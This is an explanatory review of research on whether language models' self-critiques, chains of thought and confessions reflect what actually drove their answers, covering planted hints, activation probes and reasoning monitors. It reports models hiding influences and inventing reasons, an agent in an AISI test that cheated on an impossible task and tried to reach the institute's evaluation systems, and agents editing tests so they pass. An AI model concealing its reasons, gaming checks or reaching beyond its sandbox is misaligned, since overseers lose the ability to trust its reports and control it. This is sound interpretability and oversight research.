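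These results revise the early verdict, but they are not strong evidence that written critiques help. On SAT, the researchers asked the model to revisit the puzzle and its answer and then give a new answer, without a separate critique. They didn't compare the new answer with a fresh second attempt, so some of the gain over the first answer may come from trying again. Revision also doesn't always help when answers are easy to check. Checking a Game of 24 solution takes only simple arithmetic, but DeepSeek-R1 still changed 45% of its correct solutions to wrong ones.

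When a task has no clear right answer, a different risk is that the model will revise good drafts as readily as bad ones. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue after self-critique in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The 60-year-old's assessment is closer to Codenames than to SAT. The clinician can check whether it mentions cholesterol, but nobody can check a judgement of "high risk" clause by clause, as they could a SAT solution.

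### Reflection that mostly confirms

Reasoning models often review their work without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this changes the models' answers. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight models working on mathematics problems, and used another language model to mark every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer. They counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection, and called it confirmatory if the answer stayed the same and corrective if a wrong answer became right.

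Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the first answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected it. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

In this study, passages beginning "Let me double-check" almost always ended with the same answer, so such a passage is weak evidence that the model was likely to change its answer. However, the method misses any mistake that a model corrects before its first answer, and probes of activations suggest that backtracking in the reasoning can accompany a real shift. Confirmation also isn't a fault when the answer is right, and a check that rarely finds an error may still be worth running.

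Kang and colleagues trained two small models on chains of thought cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, while keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest chains were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and corrections during reflection for 0.3. Training on reflective text therefore helped mainly by improving the models' first answers, and hardly taught them to correct themselves.

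These models had no instruction to find problems and confirmed their answers, whereas GPT-3.5 had that instruction and abandoned many of its own. No study here compares the two situations directly, but the contrast suggests that how often a model finds fault depends heavily on who starts the review and how.

*Illusions of reflection* tested critique on a more open-ended task. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply trick questions of the kind psychologists use to test reflection. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked for the price of the ball, most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy the published tests.

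The models' first attempts were valid 23% of the time. The models then explained what had gone wrong with each failed item, wrote themselves advice and tried again, which raised the rate to 44%. As in the early studies, the models revised only the items marked as failures, so the rate could not fall.

When a second attempt failed, 85% of the time it broke the same kind of rule as the first, compared with about 75% expected if the kinds of failure were unrelated. Writing a critique made little difference. After a retry without advice, 89% of second failures were of the same kind as the first, and after the model had written an explanation of its error, 84% were, a difference that could be chance. o4-mini, for example, proposed a riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoning that it did not come from the published tests. On its second attempt, it gave the same justification and proposed the same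 riddle.

Language models graded the responses in this study and agreed only moderately with human judges, so the exact rates are uncertain. The comparison between a plain retry and a retry with advice depends less on the grading, since the same models graded both. Two of the three kinds of advice did no better than the plain retry. The third, explaining the error, did better overall, but the advantage was not statistically significant for six of the eight models tested.

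### Acting on a correct critique

A failed revision may mean that the critique was bad or that the model couldn't act on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, separated the two by having a program, rather than the model, critique each draft. Nineteen models wrote short texts under precise rules, such as an exact number of words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or remove. Each model had eight revisions to satisfy all the rules at once.

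Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Acting on exact feedback about rules of this kind is close to a solved problem for those two frontier models, but not for many others, even though the feedback was complete and correct. Model size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, ahead of Qwen3 32B at 56.0%.

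When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B revised the same drafts, all written by GLM-4, Llama met every rule in 85.4% of cases and GLM-4 in 8.3%, so the quality of the first drafts does not explain the gaps between models. Some models barely adjusted to the size of the length change requested. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from 10 fewer words to 20 more. In failed runs, models also often went back to an earlier draft word for word.

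So naming a flaw and fixing it are separate abilities, and a weak model can fail to fix a flaw even when a program identifies it perfectly. For the strongest models, getting a correct critique is probably harder than revising. But a word count has an exact answer, so GPT-5.6 Sol's success does not show that it could revise well in response to a comment like "the assessment gives too much weight to age."

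### Controls that separate the three claims

Suppose the model critiques its heart-disease assessment by writing "I overlooked the cholesterol reading", and its revision discusses cholesterol. The clinician can check the critique against the draft, and a cardiologist can judge the revision. But "I overlooked" is also a claim about the model's processing, and the network may have used the cholesterol figure to reach "high risk" without mentioning it. Five controls help to distinguish these claims.

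As a control, the clinician gives the model an assessment that specialists have already approved and asks the same question. If the model finds a serious flaw in most approved drafts, finding one in the new draft is weak evidence of a real problem. This control measures the damage rate directly, but the prompt must allow "no serious problems" as an answer. Repeating the request is also useful. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), pairs of reviews by the same model shared only 52.2% of their findings, so a second critique may raise different problems from the first.

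An experimenter who plants an error in a sound assessment, for example by changing the man's age from 60 to 40, knows exactly what a good critique should mention. Saunders and colleagues used summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a note of the intended flaw. Human checkers found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. Planted errors may be easier for a model to spot than its own, because a model that gets something wrong through ignorance will usually still lack the knowledge when it reviews the draft.

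A planted error can also test the claim about causes. The experimenter presents the altered draft as the model's own work and asks how the mistake happened. The model never made that mistake, so an answer such as "I misread the age" must be made up. If the model explains planted errors as fluently as real ones, fluency is not evidence that its explanations are true.

**An irrelevant critique.** The clinician replaces the critique with one written for another patient, or with a general instruction to improve the draft. If the revision is just as good, the content of the critique wasn't responsible. Madaan and colleagues tried something similar with ChatGPT on a task of making programs faster:

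| Feedback before revision | Programs made faster |
|---|---|
| None, first draft only | 23.9% |
| None, but the model revises | 24.8% |
| General ("improve the efficiency of the code") | 26.0% |
| Specific to the program | 27.5% |

Specific feedback helped most, but the gain was small, and general feedback produced more than half of it. Specificity mattered far more on another task, rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment, where the score was 43.2 with specific feedback and 31.2 with general feedback.

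*Constitutional AI* reports that its 52-billion-parameter model often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. Asking large models for a revision without a critique worked about as well. The paper kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But a critique that is wrong about the draft can hardly be a reliable guide to what produced the revision.

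A model may judge a text differently because the text appears to be its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested this on 14 open models that do not reason at length. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors from an outside source. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives the average rate of this "blind spot" as 64.5% and recommends reviewing a draft in a new session, where it appears to the model as someone else's text.

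But *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found no such bias when models decided whether to accept a correction. Models rejected corrections that researchers had verified as good 15.3% of the time when the draft was their own, and other models rejected the same corrections to the same drafts 20.4% of the time. The difference is small enough to be chance. Both findings can be true, since a model could be slow to notice an error in its own text and still accept a good correction from someone else. Opening a new conversation for the critique takes the clinician almost no effort, so it is a sensible precaution.

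The critique-and-revision loop uses several replies, which can improve an answer even without any criticism. The simplest comparison is to ask the original question repeatedly in fresh contexts and take the most common answer. Huang and colleagues did this for a debate method in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticize each other's answers. With nine replies each, debate scored 83.0% on school mathematics and the majority vote scored 88.2%.

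*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) instead compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Self-Refine and a similar method, Reflexion, both did worse than repeated sampling. Letting the model choose from a set of candidate answers also gave worse results than counting votes over the same set, which suggests that the weak step is the model's evaluation of its own work. Voting suits questions with short answers, such as "high risk" or "low risk", but is less useful for a page of clinical reasoning, where no two drafts are the same.

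Models may also improve more by using the extra computation to re-examine the problem instead of their draft. Wan and colleagues had models restate the problem, setting out its variables and constraints, and then solve it again. After one round, DeepSeek-R1's average over five tests rose from 69% to 72%, whereas Self-Refine had reduced it to 61%. GPT-4o's average rose from 34% to 51%, compared with 36% under Self-Refine.

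Most of these controls address whether a critique is accurate or a revision helpful. Far fewer studies have examined whether the critique explains why the model wrote the draft as it did. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compared six frontier models' explanations of their own errors with the models' accuracy and confidence in other sessions, and found that the explanations could be inconsistent with both. Confessions of misconduct raise the same doubt, because a model may admit to an action without describing what led to it.

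A critique could have pointed out the wrong range in Gemma 3 27B's answer about the random-number function, and a revision could have fixed it, without either mentioning the parameter names that caused the error. The clinician can test the model's claim "I overlooked the cholesterol reading" the same way the investigators tested those names, by changing only the cholesterol in the original record and asking for new assessments in fresh contexts. If the assessments change, the model had not overlooked the reading.

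## Accounts checked against a cause or action already known

A clinician who changes only the cholesterol figure has to guess which entry in the record might matter, but an experimenter can plant a cause. Suppose they add this to the 60-year-old man's record: "A professor of cardiology considers this patient low risk." If the model's answer changes from "high risk" to "low risk", the professor's opinion is the likely cause, and the experimenter can check whether the model's account mentions it. If the account leaves out the professor and cites a normal stress test that isn't in the record, the experimenter can count both an omission and an invention.

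An evaluator can also check a model's account against a record of its actions, such as a log of the commands an AI agent ran. Neither check depends on whether the account sounds reasonable or helps someone predict the model's behavior.

### Hints that change the answer

The planted-hint method for chains of thought goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they added features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options or an opinion credited to an authority, to push models towards particular answers. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the features.

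Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models, planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, with this procedure:

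1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Count the hint as used only if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
4. In those cases, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is the number of cases that pass both steps 3 and 4, divided by the number that pass step 3. Cases where the model ignored the hint don't count, because the hint had no influence to report.

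The rule in step 3 can be wrong because an answer that changed for an unrelated reason would still match the hinted option about one time in three. But the models followed between 20.2% and 44.6% of hints on average. Chance alone would produce even the lowest figure only if about 60% of all answers changed, which is implausible for models that got most of the questions right.

The acknowledgement rate depended heavily on the kind of hint. Young leaves out the sixth kind, a reordering of the options, because it rarely changed an answer:

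| What the hint appealed to | Answers it changed | Share acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The first row shows that when a supposed earlier answer changed what a model said, the model usually didn't mention it in its reasoning. So if a model's initial lean towards "high risk" sways its full assessment, the clinician probably can't rely on the assessment to reveal this.

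Across all hints, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, and the one about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model had become more open.

All these hints pointed to wrong answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may mention a suspicious note in a patient's record because it is suspicious, but omit a sound note that influenced it just as much.

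A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a clinician who sees only the answer would miss most of them. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a final answer is much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out much else.

### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

A chain of thought might begin, "The professor thinks it's B, but let me work it out," and continue with an argument that ends at B. This mentions the hint but includes no statement that the hint affected the answer.

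*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much this distinction affects the measured rate of acknowledgement. It compares three methods on the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without a keyword raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found acknowledgements in 69.7%.

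The gap was far wider for the professor's opinion, where the acknowledgement rate was 97.3% by the keyword search with the panel and 53.9% by Claude Sonnet 4. Only the first method found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and only the second did in 2. The method also changed the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one and seventh under the other. Comparing rates from studies that use different judges therefore can't show that one model is more open than another, or that models are improving.

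Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter standard, counting an acknowledgement only if the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions without a single right answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The planted cue was evidence of the user's outlook, given either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool that the model had apparently called.

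When an answer matched the cue, every model was more likely to record the decision if the cue came in the user's message than if identical text came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Every model was also more likely to record it when the cue stated the preference plainly. A model might therefore be more likely to be swayed by a colleague's view of the patient without saying so if it finds that view in a mailbox than if the clinician pastes it into the question. However, the study planted users' preferences, not medical opinions.

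This experiment provides weaker evidence than Young's that the cue caused the answer. Each question had two sides, so an answer that took a side would match the cue about half the time by chance, and between 43% and 58% of answers matched in every condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases where the model had taken no firm position without a cue. Some matches may still have been coincidences, in which case the model had no influence from the cue to report in its reasoning.

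Asking models to be more open has had mixed results. When Gema and colleagues told 15 models to attribute relevant information to its source, the gap between the two locations narrowed for seven of them. For the Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because they became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

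Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, and also found that a notice about monitoring made almost no difference. The models mentioned planted hints in 20.7% of trials without the notice and 21.8% with it. A direct instruction to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%. But the instruction is of little use, because models given it with questions that contained no hint reported a hint in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%).

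### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests treat an incomplete explanation as a false one. A network's computation is spread over a vast number of operations, so any readable account must leave things out. An account that doesn't mention the professor may still describe other considerations that contributed to the answer.

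They tested this by sampling. If a model leaves out a hint only because each explanation is selective, some of its other attempts should mention it. They generated 128 responses per question from three small models, kept those that followed the hint, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would mention it:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of responses that followed the hint, *c* is the number of those that mention it, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a chance of nearly 90% with 16 attempts, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was a metadata tag or a black square beside an option, extra attempts hardly raised the chance for any of the three models.

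The 90% figure is compatible with most individual explanations omitting the hint. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A clinician who reads only one explanation would still have an 87% chance of seeing no mention of the hint. Repeated sampling is useful because it can reveal an omitted influence, but it doesn't make any single explanation more complete.

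Zaman and Srivastava also found that reasoning which never names a hint can carry part of the hint's effect on the answer. So the reasoning isn't necessarily added after the hint has already determined the answer. This is a good reason not to dismiss a whole chain of thought over one omission, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know about the omitted influence, as the clinician does in the heart-disease example.

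The test may also be running out of cases to score, because newer models follow fewer misleading hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this a "vanishing signal problem". The open-weight models that Young tested in early 2026 still followed at least a fifth of the hints. But the remaining cases are increasingly unusual, because a model is most likely to follow a wrong hint on a question it was unsure about. Its openness on those questions may be a poor guide to its openness elsewhere. Questions without a right answer, like those of Gema and colleagues, avoid part of this problem, because a more capable model has no obvious reason to ignore the user's politics.

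### A cause planted in the model's own reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a cause for the model's answer into its chain of thought, then asked the model about that answer. They requested lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that nearly always included Albert Einstein. In some runs, they began the model's reasoning with a sentence that ruled him out, and the model continued from there. The sentence gave either an extreme reason, hatred of humans, or a plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted his name.

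The planted sentence usually worked. Over 50 such lists, the expected item had appeared more than 99% of the time, and this fell to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the version. The experimenters then asked why the model hadn't mentioned the missing item. They counted a disclosure only if the reply restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own:

| Model | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
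|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

The models usually gave other reasons, such as a wish to cover a variety of fields. They therefore invented reasons as well as omitting the planted one, which the ordinary hint test seldom shows so directly. Qwen3-235B gave the planted reason in most cases when it was respectable but rarely when it was extreme, so its omission of the extreme reason can't be simply a failure to retrieve it.

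Hao and colleagues describe the silence as concealment. Whether that is right depends on whether the model could still see its earlier reasoning, which chat software often removes from the context before the next question. One reply in the paper refers to an emotional instruction in the model's "private" thinking, so the instruction was evidently still available in that case. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 may also be too low. The experimenters asked the question for all 30,000 hinted responses, but 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists in the plausible condition still contained the item the question described as missing. If none of those counted as disclosures, the rate among lists that left it out would be about 63%.

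The planted sentence was also out of character. A model trained to be pleasant tends strongly to give a pleasant reason when asked about such a sentence afterwards, whatever came before. The experiment is therefore a severe test of whether a model is honest about an embarrassing output, but a less direct guide to what it would report about its use of a patient's blood pressure.

### Planted preferences

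Hints test whether a model mentions an influence. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report, when asked, *how much* each of several influences counts. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the experimenters gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option with the higher score:

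score = Σ *w*ₖ*o*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the weight of attribute *k* and *o*ₖ is the option's value on it, rescaled so that different attributes are comparable. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −60, and two flats are otherwise equal. A flat with values of 0.9 for light and 0.2 for height scores 72 − 12 = 60. One with values of 0.5 and 0.8 scores 40 − 48 = −8, so Macbeth takes the first.

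The experimenters trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them any weights. They then had the models make new choices for the characters and used regression to find the weights that best accounted for those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a decision and report how heavily they weighted each attribute.

| Correlation with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
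|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The design resembles Nisbett and Bellows's experiment with the job applicant's file, in which outsiders guessed the effect of each detail as well as the subjects did. Here the models couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because a character was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The first row confirms this, since the original models had the same general knowledge but their reports were nearly unrelated to the weights. The models also couldn't work out the weights from their earlier choices, because they never made a choice and gave a report in the same conversation.

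For the last row, the experimenters trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves, so the models couldn't have memorised the test answers. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the experimenters had not planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense could have helped with these reports, because the models based their decisions for the new characters on ordinary ideas of what people like.

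These are the best results in this group of experiments, and they establish that a model can give a roughly accurate account of what influences its choices, but not that it examines the process of choosing. Training on Macbeth's choices may have separately taught the model to choose flats with low ceilings for him and to describe him as disliking high ones. It could then report the preference as a stored fact, much as a person can say they dislike coriander without tasting any. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit the study with strong controls against guessing from the input, but also note that stored self-knowledge could explain the reports without the model monitoring the decision as it happens.

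An outsider could also estimate the model's weights more accurately than the model reports them. The experimenters learned the true weights by applying an ordinary statistical method to the model's choices. The reports are easier to get, though, and might help in choosing which attributes to test. A clinician could ask a model how heavily it weighs age against blood pressure, then vary both in fresh contexts to check. But a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, so an individual figure could be badly wrong. The clinician's model has also had no training of this kind on heart patients.

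### Recorded conduct

With agents, evaluators often know what happened without having planted anything. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test of hacking skills that a faulty set-up had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and at one point it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert.

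Evaluators sometimes ask an agent afterwards whether such an action fitted the user's wishes. If this agent had answered no, it would have admitted the act and judged it correctly, but it would not have explained why it acted that way. The admission would be compatible with several possible causes, including the impossible task, a habit learned in training and a misreading of the instructions. Another model that read the same log could probably have given the same answer, so the admission wouldn't demonstrate privileged access either.

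Mehta's study shows the same gap between admitting and explaining. After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In the condition without special instructions, the models confirmed noticing the hint in 99.4% of trials but had mentioned it in only 20.7% of their original answers. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left it out. But the question was leading, and the models could have found the hint by rereading the conversation.

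A model can also notice a hint without following it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered what GDP stands for despite a tag marking a wrong answer as verified, and said afterwards that it had seen the tag and disregarded it. In the main experiment, models followed a hint without mentioning it in 382 answers. The paper lists them as admitting this afterwards in 65 of those cases and denying it in 317. Those numbers are compatible with the 99.4% only if the models usually admitted seeing the hint but denied that it had swayed them. If so, they reported the hint's presence accurately but were mostly wrong about its effect on their answers.

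In work published in December 2025, OpenAI tried to make admissions more reliable by training a model to add a confession after its answer, a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and had no effect on the reward for the answer, so admitting a violation did not reduce the model's reward. The method relies on an honest report being easier to produce than a convincing false one.

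Such training is likely to improve admissions more than it improves explanations, because a grader needs something to check the confession against. The grader can check "I edited the tests so that they would pass" against the log, but not "I edited them because the task seemed impossible", since the log records the edit but not its cause.

Evaluators also need to know how often models confess to things they didn't do, whether the models were specially trained to confess or simply asked. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 100 runs and admits it in 9 of those 10, but also confesses in 18 of the 90 clean runs. Only 9 of its 27 confessions are true. Evaluators can measure the rate of false confessions by putting the same question to agents whose runs they have checked and found clean. These checks can also miss violations. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound because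 its monitor may have missed some. A confession that matches nothing in the evaluators' findings may therefore be false, or it may point to something they overlooked.

Testing an agent's explanation of its recorded conduct requires a separate experiment. If the agent says it cheated because the task was impossible, the evaluators can repair the task and run both versions many times in fresh contexts. If the agent cheats just as often on the repaired version, its explanation was false, even though it truthfully admitted to cheating.

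## Decisions detected in activations before or during the written reasoning

When the model writes a page of reasoning about the 60-year-old man and ends with "high risk", it may have reached that answer through the reasoning, or it may have leaned towards it as soon as it read the record and then written reasoning to match. The text could look the same in both cases, so researchers check whether the model's activations already indicate the final answer while the reasoning is still under way.

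### Probes, forced answers and steering

To build a probe for the heart-disease case, researchers would run the model on thousands of records and save its activations at a chosen point, such as just before the first word of reasoning. They would label each set with the answer the model eventually gave, train a small classifier on most of them, and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the answers for new records, the activations at that point contain information about the eventual answer, but the model may not have computed an answer yet. The activations also contain the man's age and blood pressure, and a flexible enough probe could combine those into a prediction by itself.

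Forcing an answer needs no training. Researchers cut the reasoning off at some point, add the marker that normally ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and read the probability of each option. This shows which answer the model would give if it had to stop there, but the model must give one even if it was still undecided.

Steering tests for a causal effect. The researchers average the activations from cases that ended in "high risk", do the same for "low risk", and subtract one average from the other to get a direction:

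*v* = *μ*(high) − *μ*(low)

They then add a multiple of this direction to the activations *h* as the model works:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

If pushing the model's activations in a particular direction turns "low risk" into "high risk" more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, then that direction affects the answer. The model may still decide differently when nobody intervenes. If the researchers keep pushing while the model writes its final answer, they may be changing that last step rather than an early decision.

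Researchers can also remove a direction instead of adding one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the direction for the answer changed whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right in up to 23% of cases on mathematics, and whether a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right in up to 55% of cases on a logic task.

Activations can contain information that the model shows no sign of using. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied the carried 1 in additions such as 47 + 38. Probes could read the carry from the activations of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, but steering along the probes' directions did not change the carry in the sum. Dalton also replaced activations with those from a matching problem that had the opposite carry, but in 64 test pairs the model never gave the answer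 that the swapped carry should have produced. The model may store the carry in a more complicated form, or the intervention may have been in the wrong place.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers compared a probe, a forced answer and a text monitor. The monitor was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predicted the final answer using only the text of the reasoning so far.

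An ordinary probe, which uses the activations of a single token, barely beat chance on R1, with an average accuracy of 31.9% on the easier questions. A probe that learned to pool the activations of all tokens up to that point reached 88.0%. The same kind of probe scored 28.2% when trained on random labels, so it wasn't working out the answers itself. R1 evidently doesn't keep its answer in a readable form at every token.

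On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could tell where the text was heading. On the harder ones, all three started much lower and improved more gradually. To measure this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast accuracy rose for the monitor and for each of the other two methods. A gap of zero means that each stretch of text added as much to the monitor's accuracy as to the other method's:

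| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is much clearer for R1 than for GPT-OSS, whose text still lagged on the hard questions. Part of the lag may come from the monitor's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly indicated a preference, so it was bound to fall behind a probe that always guesses. But the instructions can't easily explain why the gap nearly vanished for R1 on the harder questions, since the monitor followed the same rule there.

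One of the easier questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while that probability stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of text performative.

Another question was about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe first predicted the correct answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1's reasoning went through the options. At step 38, the reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. So even a very confident probe reading partway through the reasoning can differ from the model's final answer.

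Boppana and colleagues also asked whether phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me reconsider" accompany real uncertainty. In 215 of R1's 522 responses to the easier questions, the probe was at least 90% confident at the start and never fell below that level. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations occurred 0.020 times per step in these responses, compared with 0.045 in the others. The overall rate was 0.038, which implies that about 85% of these events were in the other responses, partly because those responses contained most of the steps.

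Backtracking and reconsideration therefore occur mostly where the probe shows some uncertainty, but the paper's abstract overstates this as "almost exclusively". Their timing relative to shifts in the probe was also inconsistent. On the easier questions, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift, whereas GPT-OSS's changes of course tended to come before one. On the harder questions, R1 showed no clear pattern. A reader therefore can't assume that the model changed its answer at a particular "Wait".

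### An answer supplied in advance

When a clinician asks a model for a lean and then for a full assessment, the model writes its reasoning with its earlier answer already in the conversation. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested a similar situation in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They gave Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B multiple-choice questions with planted hints, as in the behavioural tests of chains of thought. One hint was an expert's opinion and another was a metadata tag. For the third, they wrote "The answer is (A)" in the model's turn, then had the user ask the model to explain its reasoning and give a final answer.

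A response counted as motivated if the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, resistant if the model kept a different answer, and aligned if the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway. The prefilled answer produced the largest share of motivated responses, and the metadata tag produced the smallest.

This result is a warning about asking for a lean first, but it doesn't measure the effect of doing so. The experimenters supplied every option in turn, so the model would not have chosen most of the prefilled answers, whereas a real lean is its own. The wording of the prompts also differed. With the other hints, the user told the model to think step by step, while "explain your reasoning" after an answer invites a defence of that answer. The experiment can't separate the effect of this wording from the effect of having an answer in the model's turn.

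Motivated and aligned responses both end in the hinted answer, so the text may not reveal which is which. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to tell them apart and compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, a text monitor that read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. For the expert and metadata hints, they excluded responses that mentioned the hint. Probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as the monitor after it had read all of the reasoning. Probes applied at the end did better than the monitor, though only slightly for Llama.

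In a harder test, a probe had to pick out motivated responses from all others before the model had written anything. The researchers scored it by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen motivated response above a randomly chosen response of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Average scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, so the probes did better than guessing but would often be wrong about an individual response.

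The monitor, GPT-5 nano, was a weak baseline because it is a small model with no training on the task, while the probes learned from thousands of labelled examples with the same model and the same kind of hint. A stronger monitor could solve the question itself and suspect any response that followed a hint to a wrong answer. The probes may have used a similar shortcut. If the activations contain information about whether the hinted option is a good answer, a probe could separate many motivated responses from aligned ones without detecting rationalising. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features help cause the behaviour.

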